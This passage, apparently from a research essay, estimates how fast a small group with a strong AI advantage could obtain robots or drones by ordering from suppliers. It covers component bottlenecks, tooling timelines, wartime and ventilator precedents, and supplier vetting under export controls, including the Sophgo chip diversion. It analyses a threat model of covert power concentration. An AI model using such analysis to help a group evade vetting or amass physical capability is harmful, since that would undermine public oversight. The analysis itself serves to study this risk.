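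A robot order would be harder to place, because many of the boards in a robot are the standard kind that factories are dropping. An AI company could try to use its server orders as leverage. A board maker hoping for three years of server work might make robot boards as a favour, and it often could, because the same production lines and raw materials often serve both. But this works only if the AI company buys boards itself or tells its server makers whose boards to use. Many AI developers rent their computers from a cloud company, which then has the relationship with the suppliers.

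OpenAI's attempt to secure memory is the best public test of how much priority an AI developer can get. In October 2025 it signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK. OpenAI's *Samsung and SK join Stargate* reports that the two companies planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". (A wafer start is one wafer entering production.) Contrary Research's *Is the memory shortage intentional?* estimates capacity in February 2026 at about 680,000 wafers a month for Samsung and 620,000 for SK hynix, so the target was nearly 70% of their combined capacity.

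Jie describes the 900,000 wafers a month in the agreements as a production target, not a binding order, so OpenAI had not bought a huge part of the world's memory, although many people thought it had. The timing was also vague. A South Korean presidential adviser said that OpenAI was seeking to order 900,000 wafers "in 2029", without saying how many it would buy in the years before. If that figure is the total for 2029, it averages 75,000 wafers a month, only a twelfth of the target.

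Thirteen months after the signing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to South Korea. He met about 50 Samsung executives, including the head of its chip business, and then had lunch with the chairman of SK. Samsung called the meeting a seminar on AI and management, and none of the companies announced a new memory deal. A few days before the trip, Altman had complained publicly about a "very supply-constrained environment", so TechRadar thinks it is reasonable to infer, though not certain, that he went to push for more memory.

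The agreements haven't necessarily failed. SK hynix's commitments through 2029 may include memory for OpenAI, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was producing and researching next-generation chips jointly with Samsung. But OpenAI, probably the best-known AI company in the world, got only a target, even with the South Korean president at its announcement. In September 2026 it had to pause new sign-ups for its most expensive ChatGPT plan because it lacked the computing capacity to serve more subscribers. A small group inside such a company could expect to do no better than the company, and would probably do worse if it had to order separately.

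### Metal parts are easier

Unlike chip foundries, machine shops don't require customers to reserve capacity years in advance. The United States alone has more than 17,000 machine shops, and their machines are general-purpose, so a shop that loses a customer can cut parts for another as soon as someone has written the program and set up the machine.

As a rough calculation, suppose each robot needs 40 hours of machining (an invented figure) and one machinist runs one machine for 2,000 hours a year. Making 10,000 robots a year would then take 200 machinists, less than 0.1% of the workforce of American machine shops. Making a million would take 20,000, or about 7.5%. That would be a strain but possible, and shops in other countries would add greatly to the supply.

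Skilled labour usually limits these shops more than machinery does. A shop that runs a single eight-hour shift could in theory triple its output by running around the clock, but it would have to find machinists for the extra shifts, and a good one takes years to train. Some shops run simple jobs overnight with nobody present, using a robot arm to load the machine. AI could help further by writing machining programs and preparing quotations, but someone still has to clamp the first part, notice when the tool chatters and clear jams, even overnight.

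The work would also have to go to many shops at once. Two hundred machinists are more than the staff of 12 average shops, and no shop would drop all its regular customers for a stranger. An order spread over 100 shops would take two machinists from each. The group would then have to inspect parts from 100 shops, and all the parts would have to fit together.

Metal foundries have plenty of volume but are less flexible. Foundries worldwide pour more than 100 million tonnes of castings a year. If a robot contained 20 kilograms of cast metal (another invented figure), a million robots would need 20,000 tonnes, or about 0.02% of that. But a foundry needs a new pattern or die for each new design, and a plant that pours iron pipe fittings can't switch to thin aluminium limbs. The United States has fewer than 2,000 foundries, most of them small, and they were getting busier. In its mid-year forecast,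 the American Foundry Society expected sales to grow 8% in 2026, though some of that may be higher prices.

On-demand platforms make this capacity easier to reach, but much of what they offer isn't additional, because Xometry's parts come from machine shops that a customer could call directly. The platforms also deal mostly in small orders. Xometry's marketplace revenue in 2025 was about $7,700 per active buyer. Suppose the machined and sheet-metal parts for one robot cost $5,000, an invented figure. An order for 10,000 robots would then be worth $50 million, as much as 6,500 average buyers spend in a year. That is about 5% of Xometry's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the company could probably handle it. A million robots would need $5 billion of parts, about five times that revenue. Protolabs, a rival that makes most of its parts in its own plants, is smaller, with revenue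 of about $501 million in 2024.

The platforms would be best for prototypes and the first few hundred robots. Beyond that, a buyer would probably save money by negotiating with shops directly and paying for proper tooling. Metal parts are unlikely to be the bottleneck at 10,000 robots, except for one class that ordinary shops can't make well.

### Gears for ten thousand robots and for a million

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, compares the components in a humanoid robot with global production of each and finds that most are no obstacle. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras, tens of billions of bearings and 31 billion tiny motion and pressure sensors a year. The scarcest components are high-precision reducers, the gear units in a robot's joints.

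Humanoids use three types of reducer. Planetary reducers suit joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the thighs. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and strain wave reducers are compact enough for wrists and fingers. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and 2 million cycloidal ones, and that a fairly basic humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal. World output of either type would therefore be enough for 500,000 robots, since

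3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000

An order for 10,000 robots would use 60,000 planetary reducers and 40,000 cycloidal reducers, or 2% of world output of each. An order for a million would use 6 million planetary and 4 million cycloidal reducers, twice world output of each. The same method gives the share of world output an order would use of the other components that could run short.

| Component | Share for 10,000 robots | Share for one million robots |
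|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 2% | 200% |
| Cycloidal reducers | 2% | 200% |
| Strain wave reducers | 1% | 100% |
| Torque sensors | 0.8% | 80% |
| High-resolution encoders (which measure a joint's angle) | 0.8% | 80% |
| Planetary roller screws | 0.7% | 67% |
| Motion controllers | 0.3% | 27% |
| Servo motors | 0.2% | 22% |

These are shares of total world output, most of which other customers want. For example, the roughly 570,000 robotic arms that factories make each year also need precision reducers. If the group could get 10% of world output (a guess), it would have enough reducers for 50,000 robots. That would easily cover the order for 10,000, but the order for a million would need more reducers than the whole world produces.

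More complex hands could increase the need for reducers. The robot in the Epoch study has fairly simple hands, while Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each. Denain and Rivière think such hands could require three or more times as many reducers per robot. Ten thousand robots would then need about 6% of world reducer output if demand for every type of reducer rose equally. But they also think that many useful jobs, such as warehouse work, don't need such hands, and that better software can make up for simpler grippers.

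The group's best way round a shortage may be to redesign its robots to use fewer of the scarce parts, or different ones. Cutting the number of planetary reducers in each robot from six to three would let the same supply support twice as many robots, until some other component ran short. The group could also redesign its circuit boards each week for whatever laminate and chips suppliers had in stock. Goh already advises customers to approve equivalent laminates and to specify the properties they need instead of an exact material. Human engineers find this tedious because every substitution needs checking. Very capable AI could do most of the redesign and simulation cheaply, although someone would still have to build and test the altered robot.

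The Epoch estimates leave out this kind of advantage because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers, rather than highly capable AI, direct the expansion. Their ceilings are therefore probably too low for a group that can redesign its product quickly. But they are too high for a group that has no standing with suppliers, because Denain and Rivière also assume that all the world's components go to robots.

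The study estimates that a humanoid robot factory could produce about 0.09 robots per square foot per year. At that density, assembling 10,000 robots a year would take about 110,000 square feet, and assembling a million would take about 11 million square feet, or roughly two factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. A contract manufacturer could plausibly find 110,000 square feet in a building it already has.

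The density figure of 0.09 robots per square foot a year is less certain than it looks. Denain and Rivière derive it by assuming that RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where the American company Agility hopes to make 10,000 humanoids a year, will reach 60% of that target. At the time of the study it was making between 150 and 500 a year. At that output per square foot, making 10,000 a year would take between 1.4 and 4.7 million square feet. RoboFab's present output probably reflects weak demand more than a lack of room, and car plants do achieve about 0.1 vehicles per square foot. So 0.09 is a sensible figure for a line that works well and sells everything it makes, but a new design on a new line would start lower.

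The factory would also need workers. RoboFab plans to have 500 people in its 70,000 square feet. At the same staffing per square foot, making a million robots a year would require about 79,000 workers, or about 3% of the workforce of the world's electronics contract manufacturers, though large plants usually need fewer people per unit. Recruiting that many would be a big effort, but the supply of gears would still limit production first.

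Reducer makers can expand their output. They work to tolerances of micrometres, while chipmakers work to nanometres, and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think it's reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If robots suddenly became very useful, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. A million robots would need half of world output after a fourfold increase, and between 7% and 20% after a 10- to 30-fold increase.

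But that growth would bring competition, because reducer makers would be expanding to serve many customers who wanted robots, and the group would be only one of them. If the group alone knew how useful robots were about to become, it would have to pay for much of the expansion itself by promising to buy the output of plants not yet built. In the Second World War, the United States avoided this problem by converting car factories to make military vehicles, and its annual growth in tank production rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold. A private group couldn't order an industry to change what it made, as the government could, so it would have to offer to pay.

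As far as capacity goes, drones would be easier to order than humanoids. Manufacturers made about 16 million drones in 2025, so an order for a million would be about 6% of that year's output, while a million humanoids would be more than 60 times 2025 output. Drones also don't depend on precision reducers. Producers supplying the war in Ukraine started in workshops, without traditional factories, and reached more than 2 million small piloted drones a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged, manufacturers could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 without hitting especially hard limits. In Forethought's scenario, the executive's robots end up making an army of tiny drones.

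## Is ordering faster than building?

Most of the long wait for a circuit board in 2026 was time in a queue. A customer with money or government backing can sometimes move up a queue, but can do much less to speed up the work itself. Cutting a steel mould, for example, takes about as long no matter who orders it.

A new product also needs tools, tested samples and trained workers. Ordering is faster if this preparation, plus the wait for the manufacturer's capacity, takes less time than building a factory and then doing much of the same preparation there.

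### Choosing a supplier

Choosing a contract manufacturer can take as long as building a factory. *Breaking Down the Long, Complex Sales Cycle in the EMS Industry* (Kulp, 2017) describes the process from the perspective of one supplier, MC Assembly. The customer and supplier spend 3 to 16 months finding out whether they suit each other, then 3 to 18 months on quotations, factory audits and formal proposals, and 1 to 6 months on final terms. Kulp puts the total at one to three years. Moving all the planned work to the new supplier used to take a further 6 to 12 months, but by 2017 it could take two to three years, and nobody Kulp talked to could give a good reason for the change.

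More recent figures are no better. Zetter estimates that suppliers need 18 to 26 months or more to win a programme worth over $50 million, up from 14 to 18 months before the pandemic. An order for 10,000 robots would be worth at least $300 million, six times that threshold. Zetter's estimate is based on private conversations in the trade, so outsiders can't check it.

Companies spend most of this time being cautious. A company that already has a working factory loses little by taking another six months to choose the next one, and could lose a lot by choosing badly. A group with an AI advantage would care more about speed than about making the best choice, so it could pick a supplier in a week and accept the risk of overpaying or getting a disappointing factory.

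The group would find it harder to speed up the quotation, because the supplier prepares it. Zetter, in *EMS manufacturer distribution networks waste time quoting OEM RFQs*, warns that contract manufacturers promise a quotation in two weeks but commonly allow themselves a month. One employee working full time needs at least three weeks to price a new product. Suppliers can assign more people, and some return quotations within days or hours, but the customer pays for the convenience.

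### Tools, samples and chips

Once the two sides have agreed, tooling usually takes longest. Instrumental's *Why hardware products get delayed*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews with hardware engineers, gives 12 weeks as the typical time to make production tools. Assembling a batch of early samples takes a week or two, and testing their reliability can take up to three more weeks.

These times assume that the samples pass. Instrumental advises customers to expect at least one or two critical problems in any programme, such as a case that changes colour in the heat or a display that develops bubbles. Fixing one requires another round of samples, which adds six to nine weeks. If the team has already ordered its production tools to save time, it may have to alter those too, which adds at least two more weeks. Instrumental sells a system for finding such faults early, so it has a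 reason to emphasise them.

For a simple product made of plastic and electronics, LANPDT's *Electronics Contract Manufacturing* suggests allowing 12 to 20 weeks from the request for a quote to the first production run. This is a supplier's advice to possible customers, and it leaves little time to redo a failed sample. A humanoid robot, with dozens of moving joints, would probably take longer.

Chips take even longer, about six months in total. Silicon Forward's *The Semiconductor Chip Manufacturing Process* cites a marketing specialist at the chipmaker Renesas, who says wafer processing takes 16 to 18 weeks and packaging and testing take another 8 to 10. A fault in the first chips could mean new photomasks and a second pass through the factory.

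Much of that half-year is another queue, since wafers spend most of their time in a chip factory waiting for machines, according to an article on the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. Customers can pay to shorten some of this wait. Zuhair, in *TSMC’s Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay*, reports a JPMorgan analyst's claim that some of TSMC's customers will pay up to double for faster production. A robot maker in a hurry would do better to use chips already on sale where possible.

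### Building or converting a factory

Denain and Rivière estimate that a company with unlimited money and demand could build a robot factory in China in 6 to 9 months, although 10 to 12 months is more typical. Their best precedent is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. In most Western countries, a similar project takes two years or more.

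If ordering takes LANPDT's three to five months, it would be one to six months faster than the fastest Chinese construction and at least 19 months faster than Western construction. Renting therefore saves the most time where building is slowest. But an 18-month queue at the supplier would eliminate the advantage in China and nearly all of it in the West.

Even if the group owned a factory, it would still have to wait for scarce parts and production machines. It would avoid only the wait for somewhere to assemble the robots.

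Converting an existing plant is faster than building a new one, at least in the West. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford took 8 to 10 months to switch a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. Denain and Rivière see less advantage in conversion in China, where new plants are built so quickly.

Tesla is now testing both methods with its humanoid robot, Optimus. In early May 2026, it stopped making two car models at its plant in Fremont, California, and began converting the space to make robots. Electrek called the planned four-month conversion "genuinely ambitious". *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a report by The Information that output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Managers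 wanted a line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

Tesla is building a new robot plant in Texas. Construction began at the end of March 2026, and the main steel frame was mostly complete by September, according to Zhou (2026) in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*. By then, the converted plant was making hundreds of robots a week. Digital Today reports that production at the new plant should start around summer 2027, some 15 months after construction began.

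Increasing production at Fremont is taking longer than the conversion. In October Tesla had installed most of a line that could make a million robots a year, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, said it would probably take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). Musk's forecasts have often been too optimistic. In January 2025 he expected Tesla to make about 10,000 robots that year, and a year later he admitted that none was doing useful work in its factories.

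Lambert describes some of the causes: fragile hands, parts that don't line up on the assembly line, and suppliers that can't maintain quality in large volumes. The version Tesla plans to sell will have to meet stricter durability standards than the robots it is making now. On a 2026 earnings call, in a transcript published by AllMind AI, Musk said that Optimus would be Tesla's hardest product to scale up because every part is new. Tesla could buy wheels and windscreens for a car from firms that already made them, but for the robot it had to create a supply chain or make the parts itself.

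A group that rented a plant would face the same production ramp. It would save the time Tesla is spending on construction in Texas, but the problems at Fremont come from the product and would occur in any plant that made it.

### Ventilators in 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several governments asked car and aircraft manufacturers to make ventilators. This tested how fast factories could take on an unfamiliar product.

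In Britain, planners feared in early March 2020 that the health service might need up to 90,000 beds with ventilators, when it had about 7,400 machines. On 16 March the government called on manufacturers to help. More than 5,000 responded, and officials took 17 participants forward, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020). The programme had produced about 200 ventilators by the week of 13 April, around the peak of the first wave, and about 12,300 by 30 June.

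The manufacturing programme cost £277 million, or about £18,300 for each ventilator the government bought. That total includes £113 million spent on designs, components and factory capacity for ventilators it never bought. Officials paid for many attempts at once because they couldn't tell which would succeed, and they put speed ahead of cost.

Meanwhile, the health department tried to buy finished ventilators around the world. It did slightly better at first, with about 400 by mid-April, but had only 2,600 by the end of June. Suppliers kept little stock of such complicated machines, and buyers everywhere were competing for them. Getting factories to make more was a faster way to get large quantities during a worldwide shortage than buying finished machines.

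All four designs that the government ordered from manufacturers were existing products or adaptations of them. The most successful was Penlon's modified anaesthesia machine, with about 11,700 units. A group of car, aerospace and other manufacturers built far more of them than Penlon could have alone. Officials believed that five new products could also have met the medical standard with more time, but stopped paying for the work because enough ventilators were already on the way.

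New designs ran into trouble partly because doctors were still learning how to treat the disease. The government published its first specification on 14 March and its fourth and final one on 10 April, by which time it wanted more sophisticated machines. *Accelerated innovation through repurposing*, a study of manufacturers that switched products during the pandemic, notes that some teams made design decisions so quickly that their products became unsuitable when the specification changed. A very capable AI might have finished designing a ventilator on the first day, but it would have been working to the wrong specification.

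Testing also took time that no designer could save. *OxVent* describes a new ventilator built from parts that standard ventilators don't need. The specification required more than 14 days of continuous running, and the prototype ran for 23. The team also tested it on four anaesthetised pigs. Derek Hill, a professor who had advised some of the British teams, told the Science Media Centre that scaling up existing designs had worked better than having talented people with no experience of ventilators design new ones.

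General Motors (GM) moved faster, with an existing design and one partner, Ventec, a small American company that was making a few hundred ventilators a month. Executives from the two companies first spoke on 17 March. Just Auto's *GM Kokomo plant will ship first 600 ventilators by end of April* reports that GM contacted its suppliers on 20 March and within 72 hours had a plan for obtaining every part. Crews began preparing a GM plant in Kokomo, Indiana, on 25 March. The federal contract came on 8 April. CollisionWeek's *U.S. Announces Contract with General Motors for 30,000 Ventilators* (2020) reports that it was worth $489.4 million for 30,000 ventilators, or about $16,300 each.

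The first ventilators reached hospitals about a month after the first call. GM expected to ship just over 600 by the end of April and nearly half the order by the end of June. It finished all 30,000 in 154 days, an average of one every seven minutes, according to Today's Medical Developments' *GM completes federal ventilator order*.

GM's project faced almost no queues because the government had given the work legal priority over other orders. Dan Purvis, whose engineering firm supplied the test equipment, said in an interview published by Supply Chain Dive that "we never waited in any line." The project still took months, which was close to the least time the work could take. Purvis's firm needed five weeks to deliver 141 test systems, even with GM flying many of them to Indiana by private jet. The new workers had never built a ventilator, and some suppliers had never made the parts. Purvis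 recalled that the line produced "one or two or zero" on the first day.

GM and Ventec also changed the product to suit the parts they could get. Ventec's machine combined a ventilator with four other devices, including a nebuliser and a cough-assist machine, but the emergency version was only a ventilator. A group with an AI advantage could also adapt a robot to the available parts, but it would be making something new, and it would start without GM's purchasing department, closed plant or letter from the president.

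### What faster thinking can shorten

AI can speed up the parts of a project that consist of thinking, such as drawing a bracket or working out why a motor overheats. It can't directly speed up the parts that consist of waiting for something physical to happen. As a first approximation,

total time = thinking time / speed-up + physical time

Suppose a project needs 5 months of thinking and 7 months of physical work (illustrative figures). If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 months to 7.5 (5/10 + 7). Even with infinitely fast thinking, the project would still take 7 months, so past a certain point a better AI hardly helps unless it also reduces the physical work.

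The supplier's engineers do some of the thinking. Suppose they spend 2 of the 5 months pricing and reviewing the design at their usual pace. The project then takes 3/10 + 2 + 7 = 9.3 months. The group could offer the supplier AI tools, or send a design package so complete that the engineers had few questions, but a supplier that wanted to check the design for itself would still work at its own pace. A group with its own factory wouldn't have this delay, so in this respect AI makes building more attractive compared with renting.

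There is little good evidence yet of how much AI shortens hardware work. Zetter writes that AI coding tools let companies revise hardware designs considerably faster, but gives no timings. The benefit is mostly in firmware, the software built into a device, and Zetter recommends ordinary design software for laying out the circuit board. Quoting looks easier to automate because the month a contract manufacturer spends on it is nearly all desk work, and on-demand platforms have already automated it for simple parts.

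AI could save more time by getting designs right sooner. Each failed round of samples takes six to nine weeks, nearly all of it physical work, so avoiding two saves three to four months. Better simulation should catch many faults before anyone cuts metal. It will help less with faults that nobody has thought to simulate, which reliability tests largely exist to find.

The group could also save time, as the British government did, by paying for several versions at once and dropping the ones that fail. Or it could skip tests. A group making robots for its own use doesn't have to satisfy customers, so it might accept robots whose hands wear out in a month. But it would then discover faults after making thousands of robots instead of a dozen.

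Starting from a finished design and assuming no queue, preparing to make the 10,000 robots would take roughly six months. Choosing a supplier and getting a quotation would take one month, tooling three, and one failed round of samples two. Any custom chips would also take about six months, so they would arrive at roughly the time production began. That leaves 26 weeks of the year, so the factory would have to average about 385 robots a week from the day it started. Tesla was making several hundred a week in August, but only after years of work on earlier versions. The order could arrive within a year if little went wrong. A group that started building a plant in the West on the same day would probably have no robots by then, while one building in China might be only a few months behind.

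### A billion robots a year

Some forecasts of robot production are far more dramatic. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, imagines robots good enough to do most physical jobs and asks what would happen if car plants switched to making them. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If the plants were half as efficient at making robots, by weight, as at making cars, the yearly output would be

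90 million × 1,500 / 80 × 0.5 ≈ 840 million

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the industry could perhaps reach that number in under five years. Todd guesses the expansion could go two to ten times faster than anything in history if superintelligent AI helped run it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, gives a shorter estimate. If superintelligent AI directed the whole process and governments waived their rules, he thinks the world could be making a billion robots a year, and much better ones, about one year after such AI arrived. He admits the size of the speed-up is a guess. Todd agrees that superintelligence might plausibly make the expansion about five times faster than under human direction.

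The weakest step in Todd's calculation is converting cars to robots by weight. A car is heavy because of large, simple pieces such as body panels, while a robot packs many small motors and joints into a much lighter body. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory can make nearly as many humanoids as cars per square foot of floor space. If so, the world's car plants could make around 80 million robots a year, about a tenth of Todd's figure but still 5,000 times the number made in 2025. People would still want cars, and converting only half of the plants would yield 40 million robots a year.

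Critics also say that the assembly plant is rarely what holds production back. One critic, whose objection Todd reproduces, points out that a car plant depends on layers of suppliers across a region and stops when any of them runs short. Building a billion robots a year would take about 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world now makes, and on one estimate the batteries would need ten times today's lithium production. The same critic argues that each robot would need careful calibration and a running-in period, and expects the expansion to take 20 years. Defenders of the faster estimates reply that cars and robots share motors, batteries, chips and sensors, and that a robot doesn't need the giant presses that shape car bodies.

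Maintenance is another difficulty. Todd allows a third of a robot's purchase price each year for repairs, over a working life of three years. A critic compares this with a car driven 20 hours a day, which in three years would cover about a million miles and wear out two engines and three transmissions. Its repairs might cost more than twice its price every year. In the Asterisk interview, the journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar point about a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or more robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. Short lives also limit how many robots can be working at once. If a factory makes a million robots a year and each lasts six months, no more than half a million will be working at any time.

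Wartime production is the usual precedent for the fast estimates. Denain and Rivière compiled growth rates for six products before and after a sudden rise in demand. A rate of 2 means output doubled in a year.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
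| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 |

If robot output grew as fast as American fighter production did, going from 10,000 robots a year to a million would take about four and a half years. At the growth rate for synthetic rubber, the fastest in the table, it would take three years. Going from 10,000 to a billion in five years would require output to grow tenfold every year, and none of these industries reached half that rate.

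Humanoid production grew about fourfold a year up to 2025, as fast as some of the wartime cases. But it started from almost nothing, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière don't expect that pace to be a reliable guide.

The cases in the table can't show whether superintelligent AI would do much better, because they all had human managers. For Kokotajlo's one-year estimate to hold, physical work would have to speed up as well as thinking. Just converting a car plant now takes most of a year, and the gear and battery makers would have to expand at the same time. AI might plan the conversions perfectly and start them all on the same day. Robots could then work around the clock to help build more robots, which would speed up every later round of expansion but not the first.

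A small group that relied on orders would also have to persuade factory owners one contract at a time, and any of them could refuse. In both forecasts, by contrast, much of the world's car industry changes over together, drawn by enormous profits or directed by AI with governments' help.

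## Would suppliers accept the customer?

A factory owner can turn down an order for almost any reason. The customer may look unlikely to pay, the job may be too awkward, or the law may forbid the sale. Part of the decision is customer vetting, which means checking who is ordering, what they want made and what they will use it for. A group that needed parts from a hundred suppliers would have to pass a hundred such checks, though many would be quick.

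### What a supplier wants to know

Staff usually start by confirming that the customer's company exists, finding out who owns it and comparing the names with government lists of barred buyers. Software does most of the comparing. Next they work out whether the law controls the item. This can require a specialist, because control lists describe goods by technical properties, such as a chip's processing power or the composition of a metal powder.

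Suppliers also need to know the end use, and they rely largely on the customer to tell them. A machinist may not be able to tell from an aluminium bracket's measurements what it will hold up.

The answers matter in combination. A company in good standing can buy a motor for a warehouse robot without formalities. The same motor may need a licence if it will be exported to a listed buyer or used in a missile.

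### American rules in late 2026

Three departments run most American controls. The Treasury keeps sanctions lists of people and companies that Americans may not trade with. The State Department controls weapons and other military goods, along with the technical data needed to make them. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), controls dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology.

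A supplier can face a large penalty for selling even an ordinary component to a listed company without a licence. Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026) reports that Bosch agreed to the penalty for shipping MEMS sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates between 2020 and 2024. Humanoid robots use these tiny sensors to measure motion and pressure. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule extending its controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027.

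Chip foundries have heavier duties than other suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry rule, requires a foundry to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip, whatever the customer calls it, until the foundry has good evidence otherwise. The presumption applies to chips made on 16- or 14-nanometre processes or finer ones, so it could easily cover a robot's main processor.

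BIS accepts evidence from a few trusted sources. It has approved some chip designers in advance, and it lets approved packaging firms vouch for the number of transistors in a finished product. Designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries can also count as "authorized" if they agree to let the foundry report on them to BIS every quarter. Each report lists the designer's name, products and quantities sold, and includes a vetting form. The form covers whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether anyone in the transaction is on a screening list, and general warning signs, such as a freight company as the final destination or a party that seems to be paying too much.

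The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Tesla. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it. Officials considered factors including each company's compliance record, history of buying advanced chips and ability to guard against misuse of computing resources. Authorized designers had until April 2026 to apply for approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, told S&P Global that the extension preserved the status quo for designers in allied countries.

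For over a year, it was not entirely clear whether the foundry rule still applied. Its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader regulation that BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. In a letter to BIS, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), warned that foundries might conclude they could skip the checks, although as far as the committee knew, they had kept doing them.

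In November 2026 BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule and tightened the presumption for foundries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says foundries and packaging firms now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The change largely closes a fast track through approved packaging firms, and Samsung's foundry in South Korea may lose business (이, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 2026). American officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in other countries.

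The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Chips going to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements.

### Taiwan and the European Union

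Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its plants, plans to align its export controls with the American foreign direct product rule, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). That rule extends American controls to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. By matching it, Taiwan's economy ministry aims to keep restricted chips and AI servers from reaching China through Taiwan.

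The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation lists goods that need an authorisation to leave the EU. National authorities can also require one for unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. Most sales of dual-use goods between EU countries need no authorisation, so a German company ordering gears from an Italian one will rarely need one.

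### Credit, reputation and unwanted work

Most suppliers probably refuse more customers over money than over security. Suppose a factory shipped a $300 million order for 10,000 robots evenly over 26 weeks and gave the customer 60 days to pay. Two months into deliveries, the customer would owe the factory about $100 million, nearly five times the average contract manufacturer's yearly revenue. Even a very large manufacturer would want audited accounts, a deposit or a bank guarantee before extending that much credit to an unfamiliar customer.

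A rich AI developer could pay in advance. The foundry rule's vetting form lists paying far above the usual price as a warning sign, but this is a weaker sign than it used to be because honest customers also paid such prices during the shortages of 2026.

Suppliers also protect their reputations. A factory that makes medical devices for a cautious multinational will not want to appear in a news story about its other customers. Many on-demand platforms prohibit certain work in their terms of service, commonly including gun parts. To enforce those terms, someone has to recognise the part, which is easier with a rifle receiver than with a spring.

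### The Sophgo chips

TSMC has more reason than almost any other supplier to know its customers, yet it made a very large number of chips that ended up with Huawei, which strict American export controls have barred it from serving since 2020. According to the House committee's letter, TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers in 2023 and 2024 for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered them as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo said in 2024 that it had never done business with Huawei.

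Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated the number of chips at nearly three million, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that it was more than two million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Even two million is twice the number of main processors in a million robots, if each robot has one.

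The order was unusual for the customer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* points out that the design had tens of billions of transistors, which made it hard and expensive to develop, yet it came from a little-known company with links to a maker of bitcoin-mining hardware.

In the foundry rule, issued soon afterwards, BIS explains in general terms why a foundry can miss such things. A foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse a customer's confidential design files, and engineers who have the files may struggle to tell how powerful the chip will be. Performance can also depend on packaging that another company does later. BIS had told foundries to treat a transistor count above a set limit as a warning sign, but later found that some chips below the limit were powerful enough to need a licence.

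The matter came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei processor and found a TSMC chip inside. Evertiq reported that TSMC then informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Most of the chips had presumably been delivered by then.

BIS issued the foundry rule in January 2025. It also added 16 companies to the Entity List, partly because they might divert goods to Huawei, according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. TSMC became more cautious and dropped a Singapore-based customer after an internal investigation. In August 2026, TSMC still faced a possible $1 billion penalty.

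### Drawings sent to Guangzhou

The American company 3D Systems had legitimate customers at its on-demand business, Quickparts, but sent their drawings to places where it was illegal to send them.

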